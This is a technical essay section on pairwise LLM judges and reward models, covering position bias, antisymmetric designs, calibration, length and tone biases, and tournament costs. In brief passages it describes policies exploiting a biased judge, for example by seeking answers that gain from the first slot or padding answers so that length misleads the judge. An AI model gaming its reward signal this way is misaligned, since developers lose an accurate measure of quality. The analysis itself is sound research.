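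Rankings can depend on the order in which the answers arrive. Suppose a program looks for the best of eight answers by comparing the current winner with each new answer. Suppose also that the judge favors the first slot, and that the answers are so similar that this bias outweighs every preference. The program will then return the first answer in the list if the current winner always goes in the first slot, and the last answer if the current winner always goes in the second.

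Another problem arises in methods that train a policy as a game between two players. Each player writes an answer, and its payoff is the probability that its answer wins. Zhang and colleagues describe such methods as solving a constant-sum game, in which the two payoffs add up to a fixed total, here 1.

Suppose the program uses the biased model to calculate each player's payoff with that player's answer first. A's player gets 0.80 and B's player gets 0.45, for a total of 1.25. Both players can then raise their payoffs by finding answers that benefit more from the first slot, even if neither answer gets better. A policy that plays against a copy of itself should win half the time on average, but a bias towards the first slot can give it a payoff above 0.5 under this method.

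### Correcting the verdict after training

The simplest way to enforce antisymmetry exactly is to run the model in both orders and average the results. This gives s, or a version of it based on probabilities, and works with any model that outputs a confidence, but it takes two forward passes per comparison.

A similar formula works for judges that give a grade instead of a probability. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPA*, ask a language model to grade each comparison from 1 (the second answer is much better) to 5 (the first is much better), with 3 for a tie. They then average the grade in one order with 6 minus the grade in the other:

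average grade for a = ½ (grade(a, b) + 6 − grade(b, a))

If the judge's score is 4 when a comes first and 3 when b comes first, the average is 3.5, a slight preference for a. A judge that always gives the first answer a 5 averages ½ (5 + 1) = 3 on every pair, which correctly shows that it has no preference between the answers.

Another option is to keep only verdicts that are the same in both orders. Guan and Du do this and choose a winner at random when the two verdicts disagree. *CriterAlign* (2026) applies the rule to a judge that compares pieces of code on many separate criteria. Before filtering, the judge favored the first piece on 44.4% of criteria and the second on 31.5%, and the rest were ties. Dropping only the criteria on which the order changed the verdict brought the distribution of overall verdicts close to that of human verdicts.

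If the judge outputs probabilities, filtering wastes some information. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.95 when A comes first and 0.40 when B does. The verdicts disagree, so filtering would discard the pair or pick a winner at random. Averaging gives A a probability of 0.675, because the verdict for A is much further from 0.5 than the verdict for B. Filtering also removes mostly close pairs, so the filtered training set will have a higher share of easy comparisons than the original. However, filtering makes sense for preference data when a wrong label is worse than a missing one.

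Taking a vote over repeated runs of a judge doesn't help with position bias if the answers stay in the same order, because each run has the same bias on average. Voting does average out the random variation between written analyses. *ConsistRM* (2026) tested this with up to 16 samples and found that the gains were unstable when the judge had no further training.

### Reducing the bias during training

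Shuffling the answers adds no computation and is sensible even when the developer plans to average both orders later. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning* reports that its judge, Rubric-ARM, remains stable when the answers are swapped, and its training randomises their order when collecting rewards. The judges that Rubric-ARM outperformed also differ from it in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the stability comes from randomisation.

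A developer can also penalise inconsistency directly by adding a term to the loss:

penalty = λ (f(a, b) + f(b, a))² = 4λβ²

λ sets how much weight training gives to consistency relative to fitting the labels. Training with the penalty requires a forward pass in each order for every pair, but the finished model can give a verdict in a single pass. The penalty discourages order bias on the training pairs but doesn't rule it out on new ones. A network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its log-odds toward zero, including the part that reflects which answer is better, so a large λ could push its probabilities too close to 50%.

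*ConsistRM* trains judges on their own outputs, with rewards for consistency. This made their verdicts 1.4 to 5.3 points more consistent across the two orders, which is useful, but a system that needs an exact guarantee still needs averaging.

### Building antisymmetry into the network

Training networks on comparisons is older than modern language models. In the late 1980s, Gerald Tesauro taught networks to play backgammon by training them to predict which of two possible positions an expert would choose. He called this comparison training. He also noted that the network could be designed to always rank the alternatives consistently, which is a stronger guarantee than antisymmetry because it rules out cycles too.

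One way to guarantee antisymmetry alone is to use the same network in both orders and train the difference:

g(a, b) = f(a, b) − f(b, a)

Swapping a and b changes the sign of g, whatever f is. In use, computing g is the same as averaging a trained model's log-odds over both orders, except for a factor of two. The difference is in training, where the loss applies to g and so optimises the number the developer will use. A model that is averaged only after training has had to fit each order separately. Applying the loss to g requires two forward passes per pair in training as well as in use.

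Zhou and colleagues tested this design on artificial preferences that combined an ordinary score difference with a cyclic part. They trained small networks on 80,000 pairs and compared the design with RankNet, which scores each item separately and subtracts the scores. When the preferences were purely cyclic, RankNet's accuracy was close to 50%, while the antisymmetric network's was high. When there was no cyclic part, the two did about equally well.

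These results show that training the difference still lets the network represent cycles. They don't show how much antisymmetry helps, because Zhou and colleagues didn't include a pairwise network without the constraint. On a dataset of search results, they compared two antisymmetric networks. Theirs was about 84% accurate. The other passed the difference through a steep function that pushed its output towards 1 or −1, and it became less accurate and less stable as they made the function steeper.

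Valentini-Botinhao, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting pairwise preferences between TTS audio stimuli using parallel ratings data*, did test the constraint itself. Their model, PrefNet, predicts which of two synthetic speech recordings listeners will prefer. It is a twin network, meaning that the same encoder, with the same weights, processes each recording. The model subtracts one encoding from the other to get a vector d, then calculates:

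P(A beats B) = σ(h(d) − h(−d))

Here h is a small network and σ is the sigmoid. Swapping the recordings turns d into −d, which swaps the two terms and changes the sign of their difference, so the probability P becomes exactly 1 − P. Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues argue that this should make better use of the data, because the model doesn't have to learn this antisymmetry from examples.

The model was trained on preferences derived from 12 listening tests, which were divided into four groups and held out one group at a time. Adding the constraint raised average accuracy on the held-out group from 68.8% to 71.0%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 4.2 points in three of the groups and fell by 1.2 points in the other. A simpler change, averaging the encoder's outputs over the whole recording instead of using only the last one, added another 2.9 points.

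The constraint may have been doing very little here. Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues say that h had only one layer. If that layer is linear, then h(d) is a weighted sum of the numbers in d plus a constant, and so:

h(d) − h(−d) = 2 × (weighted sum of d)

The constant cancels. The unconstrained model used h(d) alone, so it would differ only by a factor of two and by the constant, which acts as a fixed position bias. Since d is the difference between two encodings, this version of PrefNet would also be an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that scores each recording separately. With more layers in h, the same formula could represent cycles.

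This type of twin network encodes each answer only once, and a developer can store the results. But as with vector embeddings, the two answers never interact inside the encoder.

It's possible to get exact antisymmetry in a single pass while still letting the answers interact, by changing the attention itself. PairRanker is a convenient starting point, because it already scores both answers with the same output head and subtracts. Three changes would make it antisymmetric:

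- Both answers use the same marker token.
- The positions in both answers count from the same starting number.
- Attention depends on whether two tokens belong to the same answer or to different ones, but not on which answer is which.

The third change is necessary because the network could not otherwise distinguish the tenth word of one answer from the tenth word of the other. With all three changes, swapping the answers would only swap their vectors, so the difference between their scores would change sign.

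This is harder in a model with causal attention, because the developer would have to let the answers attend to each other in both directions or not at all. Either choice differs from the attention pattern the model learned in pretraining, so the model would need further training and might lose some accuracy.

The remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Does swapping exactly reverse the preference? | Forward passes in use | Can the network compare the texts directly? |
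|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling in training | No | 1 per comparison | Yes |
| Consistency penalty | No | 1 per comparison | Yes |
| Averaging both orders | Yes | 2 per comparison | Yes |
| Keeping verdicts that agree | Yes, for those it keeps | 2 per comparison | Yes |
| Training f(a, b) − f(b, a) | Yes | 2 per comparison | Yes |
| Twin network with separate encoding | Yes | 1 per answer | No |
| Order-invariant attention | Yes | 1 per comparison | Yes |

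For most developers, the practical choice is to shuffle the order of the answers in training and average the scores from both orders in use, because this works with existing models. Training on the difference between the two orders' scores is worth considering for a new model that will run in both orders anyway. Whether there is enough compute for the second forward pass depends on how many comparisons the system makes.

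### Consistent judges can still be wrong

A judge that always prefers the longer answer is antisymmetric. If its log-odds are proportional to the difference in length, swapping the answers only changes the sign. It would pass every test of position bias but judge maths answers poorly.

Consistency and accuracy often go together. In *ParaPairAudioBench*, the models ranked the same on both, with Gemini 2.5 Flash first and SpeechJudge last. But *FormalRewardBench* reports that one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was 98.4% consistent and 0% accurate, and concludes that it consistently picked the wrong proof. If that were true, reversing its verdicts would produce an almost perfect judge, which seems unlikely. The model may instead have given the same label, such as "first", in both orders. That would be extreme position bias, but it would count as consistency if the benchmark compared the labels rather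 than the proofs they referred to.

Antisymmetry doesn't prevent cycles either, because it constrains only two answers at a time. Vector embeddings are one antisymmetric model that can be cyclic. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) describe another, a family of statistical models dating from 2010, in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*. They add that a model which compares items directly needs a lot of data to learn transitivity.

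Guan and Du checked their judges for cycles and found that 89% to 98% of triples were transitive, depending on the judge and the aspect of the answers it was comparing. Their method for handling position bias may have caused some of the exceptions, because it settles contradictory verdicts at random, and random verdicts sometimes form cycles.

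## Whether seeing both answers makes the verdict more accurate

Studies disagree on whether reading two answers together helps a reward model pick the better one. It ought to help, because the model can check one answer against the other. Several groups have tested this by training a scalar and a pairwise model from the same starting model on the same preference pairs.

### Classifiers trained on the same data

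The result most favorable to joint reading is the gap on reasoning between the two Llama 3 models that Dong and colleagues trained in 2024. These are their full scores on RewardBench:

| Model | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Pairwise | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

On maths and code, the pairwise model made mistakes on 5.3% of pairs and the scalar model on 13.6%.

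The reasoning gain may not come entirely from reading both answers together, because the two models differed in other ways. The pairwise model used Llama's existing output layer for its verdict, while the scalar model needed a new layer trained from scratch. The models also had different losses and batch sizes, and the pairwise model's learning rate was two and a half times as high. A cleaner experiment would give both models the same kind of output, for example by training the single-answer model to predict the token "yes" or "no".

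*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* describes a similar comparison from 2025. Both models started from Gemma-2-27B and were trained on all the data compatible with their format. One of the tests, PPE, has one part that uses human votes from Chatbot Arena and another that measures how well the judge tells correct answers from incorrect ones in maths, science, code and similar subjects. RMB is another general test of reward models.

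| Test | Scalar | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 87.1 |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.0 |

The pairwise model again did better on RewardBench. But the scalar model was ahead by 1.9 points on the correctness part of PPE, which covers much the same skills as RewardBench's reasoning category. Some of the advantage that Dong and colleagues found may therefore be specific to RewardBench.

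Reading both answers together showed no advantage in two other comparisons. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, the pairwise model scored 1.5 points lower than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same labels. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) reports accuracies of about 73% to 74% for a Bradley-Terry model, a PairRM model and a label-token model, all trained on UltraFeedback. The same paper tested Llama 3.1 8B, without any preference training, on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The model was right only 52% of the time when it had to rank the two answers immediately, so seeing both answers is of little use to a model that hasn't learned to compare them.

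Reading both answers together was clearly better in one comparison, slightly worse in one and nearly tied in two, so it can't be a large and general advantage for classifiers that answer in a single forward pass.

### PairRanker against rankers that score answers singly

Jiang and colleagues tested PairRanker in 2023 on MixInstruct, the dataset they built for it. For each of 5,000 test prompts, a ranker had to order the answers of 11 language models. ChatGPT, which was also given the reference answer, compared all 55 pairs of answers, and each answer's number of wins determined its place in the correct ranking.

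"LLM-Blender" compares PairRanker with three rankers that score each answer separately. MLM-Scoring measures how predictable the text is to a language model, with no training in judging quality. SimCLS encodes the prompt and the answer separately and scores the answer by the similarity of the two vectors. SummaReranker, the closest of the three to a scalar reward model, reads the prompt and one answer together.

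| Ranker | Average rank of its first choice (1 is best) | First choice in ChatGPT's top three | Correlation with ChatGPT's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.14 | 29.1% | 0.00 |
| MLM-Scoring | 7.00 | 21.5% | 0.00 |
| SummaReranker | 3.66 | 57.5% | 0.41 |
| SimCLS | 3.50 | 60.7% | 0.40 |
| PairRanker | 3.20 | 65.1% | 0.47 |

Always using Open Assistant, the best of the 11 models on this measure, would give an average rank of 3.90. PairRanker improved on that by 0.70 ranks and SimCLS by 0.40.

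PairRanker's lead is evidence for the whole system more than for the benefit of reading two answers together. To rank 11 answers, PairRanker compared every pair in both orders and added up the results, so each answer's position depended on 20 comparisons. The other rankers gave each answer a single score, without a sum in which random errors could partly cancel. The rankers also used different training losses. ChatGPT made its judgments by comparing answers in pairs, so a pairwise ranker might agree with it partly because they share the same tendencies.

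PairRanker's rankings also agreed with ChatGPT's better than the BARTScore labels it was trained on did, which had a correlation of only 0.38. The network may have averaged out some of the noise in the labels. But SimCLS and SummaReranker also had higher correlations than BARTScore, so a ranker doesn't need to read the answers jointly to agree with ChatGPT better than BARTScore does.

### Reasoning judges and the scoring rules of benchmarks

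The most closely matched comparison of the two formats uses judges that write an analysis before giving a verdict. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained pairwise and single-answer judges from the same Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the same 22,000 synthetic preference pairs. The pairwise judge reads both answers and names the better one. The single-answer judge reads one answer and scores it from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. The data contain no scores, so in training this judge scores the two answers in a pair separately and earns a reward if the preferred answer gets the higher score.

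The result depends on how the benchmark scores a verdict that changes with the order of the answers. For RewardBench, PPE and RM-Bench, Whitehouse and colleagues followed the usual practice of showing a pairwise judge each pair in one random order. For JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs written by GPT-4o, a pairwise judge has to be right in both orders. They also applied this stricter rule to PPE and concluded that the single-answer judges were better.

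The stricter rule favors judges that score one answer at a time. A pairwise judge that guesses independently in each order is right in both only 25% of the time, while a single-answer judge that assigns random scores is right almost 50% of the time, because its scores don't depend on the order. The table therefore includes a more even comparison, which averages the pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders and gives the single-answer judge half credit for ties.

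| Test and model size | Pairwise, right in both orders | Single-answer, ties count as wrong | Pairwise, average of both orders | Single-answer, half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE correctness, 8B | 39.1 | 53.8 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| PPE correctness, 70B | 61.2 | 65.0 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| JudgeBench, 8B | 42.0 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| JudgeBench, 70B | 60.0 | 60.0 | 70.8 | 68.3 |

The single-answer judge's lead of almost 15 points at the smaller size disappears on PPE. The remaining differences on JudgeBench go in opposite directions at the two sizes, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points because there are only 350 pairs. I think the two formats are about equally accurate here, and the single-answer judge's advantage is that its verdict never depends on the order of the answers.

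Whitehouse and colleagues also ran each judge 32 times, taking the majority vote of the pairwise verdicts and the average of the single-answer scores. Averaged over both parts of PPE, the pairwise judge then scored 61.3 and the single-answer judge 60.4 at the smaller size. At the larger size, they scored 70.4 and 70.0. The single-answer judge gained more from the extra runs, mostly because averages of 32 scores are rarely tied.

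The near tie may have arisen partly because the single-answer judge is told to describe an ideal answer, write one out if possible, and compare the real answer with it. If the judge can write a good reference answer, it has something to compare with, even though it never sees the competing answer.

Developers can also train a model on pairs and then have it score answers one at a time. For example, *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) builds extra training pairs from single-answer examples. Its small judge beat Gemini 3.6 Flash by 11.8 points on the paper's test set, but Gemini wasn't trained for that task, so the gap doesn't measure how much the pairs helped.

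Tests with more than two answers raise a further problem for pairwise models. On RewardBench 2, a scalar model can choose among four answers by picking the one with the highest score. A pairwise model needs a rule for combining up to six comparisons, or twelve if it judges each pair in both orders, and its accuracy depends partly on that rule.

### Length, tone and other superficial features

Reading two answers side by side makes their differences easier to detect, including differences that shouldn't matter. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that language-model judges favored long answers and an authoritative tone more strongly when comparing two answers than when scoring each alone.

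In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four prompted judges from the Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. Another language model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, complex or flattering, and was instructed not to change the facts or correct any errors. The judges switched their preference to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The pairwise results combined both orders, so position bias doesn't explain the difference.

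Tripathi and colleagues stress that this experiment measures changes in preference, not accuracy. It also lacks a control in which the losing answer gets a neutral rewrite. Some of the original preferences must have been weak, and any rewording might have reversed them.

A second experiment used prompts with three formatting instructions, which a program can check. When two answers both followed all the instructions and differed only in style, the judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. In direct comparisons, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although ties were allowed.

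Part of this contrast comes from the coarse scale. Suppose a judge values two equally good answers at 5.0, but an assertive tone adds 0.3 to one of them. On a whole-number scale both get a 5, while a direct comparison favors the assertive one. A scalar reward model doesn't round, so it would score them 5.0 and 5.3 and prefer the assertive answer too. Rounding can also hide real differences in quality, as it did in the HelpSteer2-Preference ratings.

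Rounding explains the results less well when one answer was really worse. Tripathi and colleagues compared an answer that followed all three instructions with one that broke one, two or all of them. Without changes in tone, both formats usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer was made more assertive, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed. A program could verify that the pairwise judges were wrong in these cases.

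The same weakness can distort a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in the ranking based on pairwise verdicts but moved less in the one based on scores.

These judges weren't trained as reward models and wrote no analysis before their verdicts, so the effect may differ in size in a model such as PairRM. Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily remove it, since human raters can also favor a confident tone. Scalar models have a version of the problem too. Dong and colleagues found that their scalar model's scores had an average correlation of 0.06 with answer length, compared with 0.19 for an older scalar model. They suggest that part of the difference comes from the training data, because the preferred answers in several of their datasets were shorter than the rejected ones.

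Models that judge speech can be just as sensitive to irrelevant features. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports that judges consistently preferred louder recordings in pairwise comparisons, but that their separate scores often barely reflected this preference. One judge, UniSRM, gave a recording almost the same score after the researchers added a second of silence at each end. When it compared the two versions directly, its preference for the padded one fell to 0.069. Other judges gave mixed results or many ties, so this bias against silence isn't universal. Before relying on a judge, a developer could use such comparisons to find out which features affect its verdicts.

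Jeong and colleagues propose a compromise called PRePair, in which the judge reasons about each answer separately before comparing the two. PRePair made pairwise judging more accurate on LLMBar, an adversarial test, and beat separate scoring on MT-Bench. So the bias seems to depend partly on how the judge compares the answers, not only on having both in the input.

### Whether a confidence of 0.8 means 80%

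A model is calibrated if its verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 agree with the labels about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other confidence. Accuracy doesn't measure this. A model that is right on 75% of pairs has the same accuracy whether it always reports a confidence of 0.75 or 0.99, but it is calibrated only if it reports 0.75.

Cross-entropy training gives some reason to expect a judge to be calibrated on pairs that resemble its training data, but memorising labels and reinforcement learning can both make it overconfident. Scalar models aren't a safe alternative, since *CE-RM* (2026) and Whitehouse and colleagues both cite earlier work that found Bradley-Terry reward models poorly calibrated.

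A developer can check a pairwise model's confidence by testing it on labelled pairs kept out of its training and grouping the results by confidence. Suppose the model's confidence is near 0.8 on 400 pairs, and it is right on 280 of them, or 70%. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the model is clearly overconfident in this group. Dividing its log-odds by about 1.6 would lower 0.8 to 0.7 without changing any verdict. If the same divisor works for the other groups, this correction is enough.

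The test labels have to match what the model's confidence is meant to predict. Suppose that whenever the model gives the first answer a confidence of 0.8, exactly 80% of raters prefer that answer. If each test label comes from one random rater, the model is right 80% of the time and looks calibrated. If each label is the majority vote of three raters, the model is right about 90% of the time and looks underconfident.

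A single verdict can also look more certain than the judge is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on pairs of answers whose scores differed by an average of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. When forced to choose, the judges picked winners, but for many pairs with nearly equal scores the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated. The paper treats this as a reason to distrust pairwise winners, which is fair for a single run. But if a judge picks each of two equally good answers half the time over many runs, the vote share is 0.5, which is correct. A consistent preference for one of two equally good answers, like the preference for assertive answers in the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, is a more serious problem because repeating the comparison doesn't correct it.

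Calibration can also fail when a newer policy writes the answers. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 0.8, and for a third of those pairs its only evidence is that one answer is longer. If a new policy pads its answers until length no longer indicates quality, the model will be right on only half of that third. Its accuracy on such pairs overall then falls to about 70%, but its confidence stays at 0.8.

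A good result on an existing dataset doesn't show that a judge will be accurate on a new policy's answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a judge of creative writing whose verdicts match 79% of labels derived from readers' votes on pairs of stories. According to the paper, this figure doesn't establish agreement with people on stories written by a policy after training against a judge. Developers need to collect new labels on that policy's answers and repeat the calibration check on them.

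### Tasks on which joint reading has helped

The results from Whitehouse and colleagues differ by subject. These are the accuracies on the correctness part of PPE with 32 runs per judgment:

| Subject | 8B pairwise | 8B single-answer | 70B pairwise | 70B single-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 67.5 | 62.0 | 79.9 | 81.2 |
| Maths (MATH) | 76.6 | 71.6 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 55.7 | 56.6 | 66.5 | 67.3 |
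| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 54.6 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 81.9 (probably 66.9) |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 54.9 | 52.8 | 67.2 | 70.8 |

The paper reports a code score of 81.9 for the larger single-answer judge, but its average of 74.8 across the five subjects is possible only if the code score is about 66.9.

Reading both answers together raised the small judge's accuracy by about five points on maths and general knowledge, but barely helped the large judge. A plausible explanation is that a weak judge often can't solve the problem itself, but can see where two solutions diverge and check that step. A stronger judge can find the error without a second solution to compare.

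*To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) found a similar pattern when judges assessed the quality of written reasoning. The test combined correct solutions with versions produced with a hint, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments as the reference. Small models that scored one solution at a time did little better than guessing, while pairwise judging worked more reliably across all the models tested. The paper uses different measures for the two formats, so it doesn't give the exact size of the advantage.

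The reasoning gain that Dong and colleagues found on RewardBench also fits this explanation, since their model had 8 billion parameters and had to judge without writing out any steps. The results on code are harder to explain. The reasoning category, where their pairwise model did so well, includes code, yet the small single-answer judge of Whitehouse and colleagues scored six points higher on code than its pairwise counterpart.

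## What it costs to rank many answers

Reading two answers together improves accuracy modestly at most, so the extra compute matters. A scalar reward model ranks n answers in n forward passes and sorts the scores. A model that embeds each answer as a vector also needs n passes. A pairwise model that compares every answer with every other needs n(n − 1)/2 passes, or n(n − 1) if it reads each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. For 16 answers, the scalar model needs 16 passes and the pairwise model needs 120 or 240.

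### Counting tokens

The difference is larger in tokens than in passes, because each pairwise input contains two answers. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens and each of the 16 answers has 500. The scalar model processes 16 × 700 = 11,200 tokens. The pairwise model processes 1,200 tokens per pass, so comparing all pairs in both orders takes 288,000 tokens, about 26 times as many. A knockout tournament, in which the loser of each comparison drops out, needs only 15 comparisons, or 18,000 tokens if each pair is compared in a single order.

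Comparing every pair of answers in both orders takes a lot of compute because the model processes each answer 30 times. Putting two answers in one input doesn't take much compute by itself. If a developer splits the 16 answers into eight pairs and runs each pair once, the model processes 9,600 tokens. This is fewer than the scalar model processes, because the two answers in each pair share one copy of the prompt.

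### What a cache can reuse

In a model with causal attention, inputs that begin with the same text produce the same results for that text, so the server can store and reuse those results. This is called prefix caching. It suits the label-token format well because each input begins with the prompt, followed by the first answer. The server can reuse the results for both whenever the same prompt and first answer appear again.

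Over all 240 passes, a caching server processes the prompt once (200 tokens), each answer once in the first slot (8,000 tokens) and a second answer in every pass (120,000 tokens). The total is 128,200 tokens, less than half the original 288,000. The server can't reuse the vectors for a second answer, because they depend on the answer before it. Caching the prompt also helps the scalar model, which now processes 8,200 tokens, so the full comparison still processes about 16 times as many tokens.

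Keeping one answer in the first slot saves more tokens. Comparing all 16 answers with a fixed reference answer that always comes first takes only 8,700 tokens, which is close to the number needed to score them singly. However, this doesn't correct the position bias.

A bidirectional encoder such as PairRanker's DeBERTa can't use prefix caching. Its prompt tokens attend to the answers that follow them, so the prompt's vectors change with every pair.

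### PairRanker's three ways to pick a winner

Jiang and colleagues put PairRanker's confidences into a matrix and propose three rules for choosing an answer from it. In this small example, each row is the answer that comes first and each column is the answer that comes second. A positive number favors the first answer.

| | A second | B second | C second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | – | 0.6 | 0.9 |
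| B first | −0.2 | – | 3.0 |
| C first | −0.1 | −2.4 | – |

The rule called MaxLogits adds up an answer's row and subtracts its column:

- A: (0.6 + 0.9) − (−0.2 − 0.1) = 1.8
- B: (−0.2 + 3.0) − (0.6 − 2.4) = 4.6
- C: (−0.1 − 2.4) − (0.9 + 3.0) = −6.4

MaxLogits therefore picks B. MaxWins counts the passes each answer wins. A wins four, B wins two and C wins none, so MaxWins picks A.

The third rule is a single pass of bubble sort. It goes through the answers in random order and keeps the better of the current leader and the next answer. If the order is A, B, C, it first compares A with B. The difference between the two entries for this pair is 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8, so A stays in the lead. It then compares A with C. The difference is 0.9 − (−0.1) = 1.0, so A wins.

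MaxLogits picks B because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Dividing the MaxLogits totals by 2n gives the scores that fit the order-averaged confidences with the smallest squared error. The rule uses the data well if the confidences are score differences plus noise, but it can pick the wrong answer if the judge's confidences are too high on easy pairs.

Because the bubble run makes only n − 1 comparisons, Jiang and colleagues describe its complexity as O(n), the same as scoring answers singly. Each comparison uses both orders, however, so the run takes 2(n − 1) passes. For the 16 answers above, that is 30 passes and 36,000 tokens, more than three times as many tokens as the scalar model processes. The run finds only a winner, not a full ranking.

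In their 2023 experiments, the cheaper rule lost little quality. These are the results for choosing among outputs of one fine-tuned model per task, measured by similarity to reference texts:

| Task and measure | Default output | Bubble run | MaxWins | MaxLogits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (ROUGE-1) | 44.56 | 47.29 | 47.29 | 47.39 |
| Sentences from given concepts (CIDEr) | 15.48 | 15.93 | 15.91 | 15.86 |
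| Chinese–English translation (BLEU) | 19.29 | 20.36 | 20.30 | 20.47 |

The bubble run kept over 90% of MaxLogits' improvement on summaries and translation, and did slightly better than MaxLogits on the third task. MaxLogits and MaxWins differ by at most 0.17 points here, although Jiang and colleagues call MaxLogits "much better". When they repeated the bubble run and took the most frequent winner, MaxLogits overtook this method once both had enough comparisons.

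Speed also depends on how many comparisons can run at once. All the comparisons in a full matrix can run in parallel, while each step of a bubble run needs the result of the previous one.

### Knockouts with an unreliable judge

A knockout of 16 answers has four rounds, and the comparisons within a round can run in parallel. The best answer has to win four comparisons. If it wins each one independently with probability 0.8, it wins the knockout with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

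A sequential run such as the bubble run does worse under the same assumption. An answer in position k has to beat the current leader and then the 16 − k answers that follow. The answer in first position has no leader to beat but must win all 15 comparisons. Averaging over the 16 equally likely positions gives:

(0.8¹⁵ + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁵) / 16 = 0.24

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives the knockout formula and presents it as an idealization. The relevant probability is the best answer's chance of beating the opponents it actually meets, which can differ from the judge's average accuracy. Opponents in later rounds have already won several comparisons, so they are usually harder to beat.

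Comparing all pairs doesn't guarantee finding the best answer either. If the better answer wins every comparison with probability 0.8, the best of 16 answers wins an average of 12 of its 15 comparisons, and the second best wins 11.4. Each total has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the second best will often finish ahead. An average answer wins only 7.5 comparisons on average, so it rarely comes first.

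Often, any correct answer will do. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that choosing the answer with the most wins across all pairs gives an acceptable answer if the judge always prefers acceptable answers to unacceptable ones. If 5 of 16 answers are acceptable, each of them wins at least 11 comparisons, while an unacceptable answer can win at most 10. Mistakes or cycles among the acceptable answers don't matter. A knockout has the same guarantee with only 15 comparisons, because an acceptable answer can lose only to another acceptable one.

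When the judge makes mistakes on such pairs, repeating each comparison can help. If the majority of five verdicts decides each match, the probability of a correct result rises from 0.8 to 0.94, and the best of 16 answers wins the tournament about 79% of the time. This takes 75 passes. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real judges tend to repeat the same errors.

Guan and Du tested the effect of asking more questions per match, using GPT-5.2's solutions to problems from two maths competitions, AIME and HMMT. When each match was judged by asking once which solution was better, a knockout of eight solutions reached 66.7% accuracy on AIME and 28.0% on HMMT. Asking the same question five times raised accuracy to only 69.3% and 31.2%. Asking five different questions, on aspects such as calculation errors and edge cases, raised it to 82.7% and 39.8%. Guan and Du attribute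 the difference to correlated errors when the general question is repeated.

Guan and Du also measured how much accuracy a knockout loses by not comparing every pair. They used 300 chess problems in which the model had to complete a legal move. A randomly chosen GPT-5.2 answer was right 57.3% of the time, and a perfect judge choosing among eight answers would have scored 80%. A knockout with seven matches scored 70%, and comparing all 28 pairs scored 75.7%. The knockout therefore achieved only 56% of the possible improvement over a random choice, compared with 81% for the full comparison, though Guan and Du say it captures most of the available signal.

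The draw can also affect the tournament's accuracy, which ranged from 36.6% to 40.9% over five random draws on GPT-5.2's HMMT solutions. This 4.3-point range is larger than the tournament's 3.2-point lead over a method that approves or rejects each solution separately, although Guan and Du consider such variation small.

If preferences form a cycle, the draw can decide who wins a knockout tournament. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while D loses to all three. Whichever of the three meets D in the first round wins the tournament. For example, if A meets D, then B beats C in the other match and loses the final to A. Comparing all pairs would show the developer that A, B and C are tied with two wins each.

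### Sorting, sparse pairings and reference answers

A developer who wants a full ranking can use a sorting algorithm such as merge sort, which ranks 16 answers with at most 49 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Merge sort assumes transitivity, so if A beats B and B beats C, it may never compare A with C. One wrong verdict can therefore misplace several answers, and if the verdicts form a cycle, the ranking depends on the starting order.

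Some uses don't need a full ranking. To build a preference pair from the best and worst of 16 answers, a developer can compare them in eight pairs, then run one knockout among the winners to find the best and another among the losers to find the worst. This takes 8 + 7 + 7 = 22 comparisons.

Another method compares each answer with a few others and fits a score to the results, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. If each of the 16 answers is compared with four others, there are 32 comparisons. Raw win rates would be misleading here because they depend on which opponents an answer had. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new answer with the current best, worst and median ones, so it fits Bradley-Terry scores, which account for the strength of the opponents.

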